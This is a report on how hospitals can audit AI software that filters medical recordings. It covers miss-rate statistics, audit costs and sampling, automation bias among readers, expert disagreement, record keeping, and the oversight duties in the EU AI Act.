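Suppose staff audit n unflagged recordings and find no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%.

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an audit of 300 recordings finds no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of recordings audited. The limit is higher if the audit finds any misses.

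| Recordings audited | Upper limit with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

This miss rate is the share of unflagged recordings that contain a missed finding. For a rare finding, it can be far lower than the share of findings that the AI misses. In the study of 14,606 heart recordings, about 67 in 10,000 patients had ventricular tachycardia lasting at least ten seconds. At that rate, a detector that never flagged anything would still have a 13% chance of passing an audit of 300 recordings with no misses found.

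A service can calculate the lowest sensitivity consistent with its audit by dividing its confirmed findings by the sum of those findings and the most misses the audit allows. At the rates in the Finnish study of atrial fibrillation and flutter, 1,000 recordings would include 137 correctly flagged ones and 853 unflagged ones. If an audit of 300 unflagged recordings finds no misses, there could still be up to about 9 among the 853, so sensitivity is at least 94%. For ventricular tachycardia, the same number of recordings would include about 7 correctly flagged ones and 976 unflagged ones. The same audit result allows up to 10 misses, so sensitivity could be as low as about 40%. For findings this rare, a service learns more by running the software on recordings known to contain them.

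The rule also assumes that the auditor finds every miss. If an auditor detects only half of them, roughly the rate of the experienced readers in Beg and colleagues' fatigue experiment, a clean audit of 300 videos puts the miss rate below 2%, not 1%.

Finally, the 300 recordings need to be independent. In the Scottish hospitals, 7% of patients produced more than 90% of the alerts, so 300 suppressed alerts drawn at random might come from only about 30 people. If the filter fails on one patient's unusual signal, the audit could find dozens of misses or none, depending on whether it includes that patient. Taking one or two alerts per patient avoids this.

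### What an audit costs

In the European capsule study, AI saved 49.8 hours of reading per 100 videos. Reading 10 of those videos in full, at the 33.7 minutes each that standard reading took, would use 5.6 hours, or 11% of the time saved. That is a manageable amount of time, but ten videos provide very little evidence, and a service that audits one video in ten must process 3,000 to audit 300.

The cost of auditing 300 recordings depends mostly on how long each takes to read without AI.

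| Recording | Minutes to read in full | Hours for 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second ECG | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 24-hour Holter, conventional software | 6.0 | 30 |
| Small-bowel capsule video | 33.7 | 169 |
| 24-hour EEG | 38 | 190 |
| Colon capsule video | 47.3 | 237 |

(The Holter figure is a median, so the true total is probably higher.)

A hospital that reads 300 small-bowel videos a year saves about 149 hours, less than the 169 it would need to audit them all. Auditing 30 a year takes 17 hours, but even if the hospital finds no misses that year, it can conclude only that the miss rate is below 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take ten years, by which time the manufacturer would have replaced the software. Hospitals can solve this by pooling their audits. Ten such hospitals using the same software version and threshold would together audit 300 videos in a year. A small hospital that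 cannot pool should rely more on the manufacturer's evidence and use its own audit to catch gross failures.

### Random, risk-based and continuing audits

A random audit gives every unflagged recording the same chance of selection. It is the only simple way to estimate the miss rate, and the rule of three applies directly to its results.

A risk-based audit concentrates on recordings where a miss is more likely, such as those that scored just below the threshold, have a noisy signal, or come from patients whose symptoms continue after a normal report. It finds more misses per hour of reading, but its raw miss rate overstates the rate among all unflagged recordings. Suppose a service has 1,000 unflagged recordings, 100 of which scored just below the threshold. Staff audit 50 of these and find four misses, then audit 100 of the other 900 and find one. The raw rate is 5 in 150, or 3.3%. Scaling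 up each group separately gives 8 misses among the 100 and 9 among the 900, so the better estimate is 17 in 1,000, or 1.7%.

A continuing audit takes a small sample every month to catch changes such as a software update, a new recorder or a different mix of patients, but small samples are slow to catch them. If the miss rate jumps to 5%, a monthly audit of ten recordings has a 40% chance of finding at least one miss in the first month and a 79% chance within three months. A service should therefore run a larger audit right after an update and restart its count, since earlier clean results apply to the old version. In the US study of heart monitor alerts, random review covered up to 15% of transmissions.

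### When the audited recordings are not a random sample

A Chinese study shows how much the choice of audited recordings matters. *Opportunistic Screening of Wolff-Parkinson-White Syndrome using Single-Lead AI-ECG Mobile System* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,566,626 ECGs that 87,836 people recorded with a portable device. Each lasted between 30 seconds and 5 minutes, so the results do not transfer directly to a two-week trace. The AI looked for Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical connection in the heart that occasionally causes sudden death. It flagged 16,457 recordings, and reviewing only those would cut cardiologists' work by 99.5%.

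Three senior cardiologists read 500 randomly chosen flagged recordings and confirmed the syndrome in 5.6% of them. Cardiologists reviewed 46,120 unflagged recordings and found it in 0.065%. The rate was 86 times as high in flagged recordings, but there were 216 times as many unflagged recordings. If both rates held for all the recordings, about 922 flagged and 2,308 unflagged recordings would show the syndrome, and the AI would have missed 71% of the recordings that show it.

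That conclusion depends on the 1.3% of unflagged recordings that cardiologists read because users had asked for a review. In 79% of these, the AI had reported some other heart problem. People with palpitations may be more likely to ask, which would make the 0.065% too high for unflagged recordings in general. It could also be too low, because among flagged recordings, cardiologists confirmed the syndrome in only 1.26% of those that users had sent in, less than a quarter of the rate in the random sample. If the same pattern held among unflagged recordings, the AI would have missed the syndrome in about 10,000 of them.

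The same data give three very different answers for the share of affected recordings that the AI flagged.

| Method | Affected, flagged | Affected, unflagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the recordings that users sent for review | 25 | 30 | 45% |
| Scale up the random sample for flagged recordings and user requests for unflagged ones | 922 | 2,308 | 29% |
| Scale up user requests for both | 207 | 2,308 | 8% |

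Huang and colleagues report the 45% as the AI's sensitivity. It is probably too high, because users were nine times as likely to request a review after a flag, which gave flagged cases a better chance of being counted. None of the three estimates is reliable. All three are also calculated per recording rather than per person, and the average user made 41 recordings, so some of the missed recordings may belong to people whom the AI flagged on another day.

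Reviewing a random sample of unflagged recordings would have settled most of this. Reading 10,000 of them at 20 seconds each would take 56 hours. The sample would contain six or seven cases if the 0.065% estimate is right, and about 29 if the true rate is more than four times as high. The analysis also left out 617,471 low-quality recordings, about 15% of the original total, and a real service would have to decide what to do with them.

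### Over-reliance, speed and experience

Audits can show that reviewers miss findings, and studies of how people read with AI help explain why. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily, could make someone reviewing a long recording accept false flags or stop looking at the parts between flags.

The most relevant evidence on the second problem comes from the Japanese capsule study by Miyazono and colleagues. Its readers saw the whole video but recorded no lesion that the AI hadn't boxed. This may only mean that the boxes covered nearly everything, since the AI ran at a very low threshold and the readers missed just 18 of 1,550 lesions.

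Those 18 lesions could show which explanation is right. Readers without AI found all of them, so a person could see them. If the AI marked them, the AI-assisted readers dismissed correct flags. If it did not, those readers found none of the unmarked lesions that a colleague found without help, which would be a sign of over-reliance. Miyazono and colleagues do not say how many of the 18 the AI marked. They note that bubbles, debris or a partial view often obscured the missed lesions and could have made them hard for the AI to detect, which suggests that it left at least some unmarked.

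In their letter about the study, *Open‐Source Artificial Intelligence in Small‐Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Toth and Koulaouzidis (2026) ask researchers to report whether experts, non-experts and trainees still find lesions in unflagged segments. A service can test this itself by removing the flags from a few recordings with known findings and mixing those recordings into the ordinary queue. It should tell readers beforehand that it runs such tests, and a colleague should make sure that the tests don't affect the patients' real reports.

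Speed probably plays a part too. The Japanese readers read faster with AI, and someone who slows down at each box and speeds up in between gives the unflagged frames less attention than they would in an ordinary reading.

Experienced readers seem less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, though the clearest experiments did not use long recordings. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with false AI flags. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without the flags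 and 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

### Bowel-cleansing scores

A colon capsule study found a similar difference between more and less experienced readers. Readers must judge how clean the bowel was, because a dirty bowel can hide polyps and the patient may then need a colonoscopy. They normally judge this while watching the video, so software that lets them skip most of it takes away their basis for the judgement.

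*Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy* (Lei, Gaya and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI-assisted replacement for watching the full video. Nine readers watched 25 random videos from CESCAIL in full and scored the cleanliness of each from 0 to 9. Between 8 and 24 weeks later, eight of them scored the videos again using an AI-generated timeline of cleanliness and the six dirtiest frames from each section of the colon. They could also look at a few neighbouring frames.

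The table shows how well the readers agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Readers | Full video | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Experienced (more than 500 videos) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Less experienced | 0.88 | 0.56 |

With AI, all four experienced readers gave scores close to their own earlier ones, but two of the four less experienced readers gave scores almost unrelated to their earlier ones. Lei and colleagues suggest that less experienced readers relied on the AI's timeline while experienced readers judged the images, but the study did not measure what the readers looked at. The AI condition also removed most of the video, which may explain some of the disagreement.

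Cleanliness scores were 1.46 points lower on average with AI. This is unsurprising when readers see mainly the dirtiest frames, since a patch that looks dirty in one frame may be clearly visible in another. The article does not make clear whether the 1.46 refers to the total score or to a single section of the colon. If it is the total, a video that scored 7 without AI would, on average, fall below the pass mark of 6 with it, and the patient could have an unnecessary colonoscopy. A service that adopts flag-only reading of colon capsules should keep a full-speed viewing for cleanliness, at least for less experienced readers, and subtract the time this takes from the time saved.

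### When the experts disagree

An audit needs someone to decide what counts as a miss, and experts often disagree. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this disagreement matters. Electrographic status epilepticus, which needs urgent treatment, is seizure activity on an EEG that lasts at least ten minutes or fills at least 20% of an hour. The researchers collected 604 EEGs, with a median length of 3.1 hours, from a ten-electrode headband. Five to seven experts read each one independently, without clinical information.

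A majority of the experts found the condition in eight EEGs. But when the researchers tried every possible group of three experts and counted a case whenever two of the three agreed, the total ranged from 4 to 18 depending on the group. One expert identified only one of the eight cases, while another identified all eight but also reported the condition in 14% of the other EEGs.

The AI's measured sensitivity changed with the reference, although its output stayed the same.

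| Reference | Cases | AI sensitivity | AI specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all experts | 8 | 87.5% | 93.9% |
| Two of three experts, all combinations | 4–18 | 71.4% (median) | 93.9% (median) |
| Only the 582 EEGs on which at least 80% of experts agreed | 2 | 100% | 95.2% |

Specificity barely moved because nearly 600 EEGs were negative under every rule. A service can therefore estimate its false flags, but not its misses, with reasonable confidence from a study like this. The AI flagged 43 EEGs, 36 of them false by the majority's reading. Alsherbini and colleagues argue that 34 of the 36 were still useful because they showed short seizures, other abnormal patterns or slowing. Counting the 13 that showed only slowing as useful is generous, and a reviewer has to spend time on every false flag. Several of the paper's authors work for Ceribell, which makes the headband and the AI.

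The researchers also calculated that if each expert had assessed only the flagged EEGs, sensitivity would have stayed the same and specificity would have improved. This is encouraging for flag-only review, but the calculation reuses judgements the experts made without seeing any flags, so it cannot show whether they would rely too heavily on the AI.

Several precautions make disagreement easier to handle in an audit:

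- Agree on definitions first. Mushtaq and colleagues report high agreement between their capsule readers (a kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and credit a consensus meeting and a clear data form. Agreement doesn't prove that the readers were right, since they may share the same mistakes.
- Keep the person under test out of the reference. In the EEG study, the experts' median sensitivity was 75% when their own votes counted towards the majority and 60% when they did not.
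- Report disputed findings separately. If an audit of 300 recordings finds one agreed miss and one disputed miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1.6% or 2.1%, and the service should give both.
- Use the patient's later course where possible. A biopsy, a second test or a response to treatment can settle a dispute that another reading of the same signal cannot.

### What to keep

Suppose a patient has a negative capsule report and, eight months later, surgeons find a tumour in the small bowel. To find out what went wrong, staff need four things from the original examination:

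- The full recording, including everything the AI did not flag. It shows whether the tumour was visible at all.
- The software version, the threshold and any other settings that affect flags, such as a minimum episode length, with the date of each change. Rerunning a newer version would show only what that version does.
- Every flag and every suppressed item, with its score and its position in the recording. A count alone is not enough.
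- The reviewer's decision on each flag, with a name and a time, and the AI's output before and after any correction.

The same records make routine audits possible. For implanted heart monitors, an audit can cover only the strips the device stored. When a company runs the software or does the pre-reading, the contract should specify who keeps each item, for how long, and how quickly the hospital can get it.

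### Human oversight in EU law

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires the manufacturer of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

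The European Commission's *Article 26* covers organisations that use such systems, which would include hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must inform the supplier and the authorities and stop using it. They must also keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

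These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for AI in products under existing EU safety laws to 2 August 2028, and Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that this includes medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, so a public hospital should check whether that deadline covers it.

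The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from nearly all of the Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union.

Neither article requires hospitals to review a sample of what the AI did not flag, or sets an acceptable miss rate. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for the patient whose tumour was discovered after eight months, or for an audit that runs over a year. If the logs are stored on the manufacturer's servers, as they may be with a filter like AccuRhythm, the hospital's duty to keep them may not apply, and the hospital would have to secure access through its contract.
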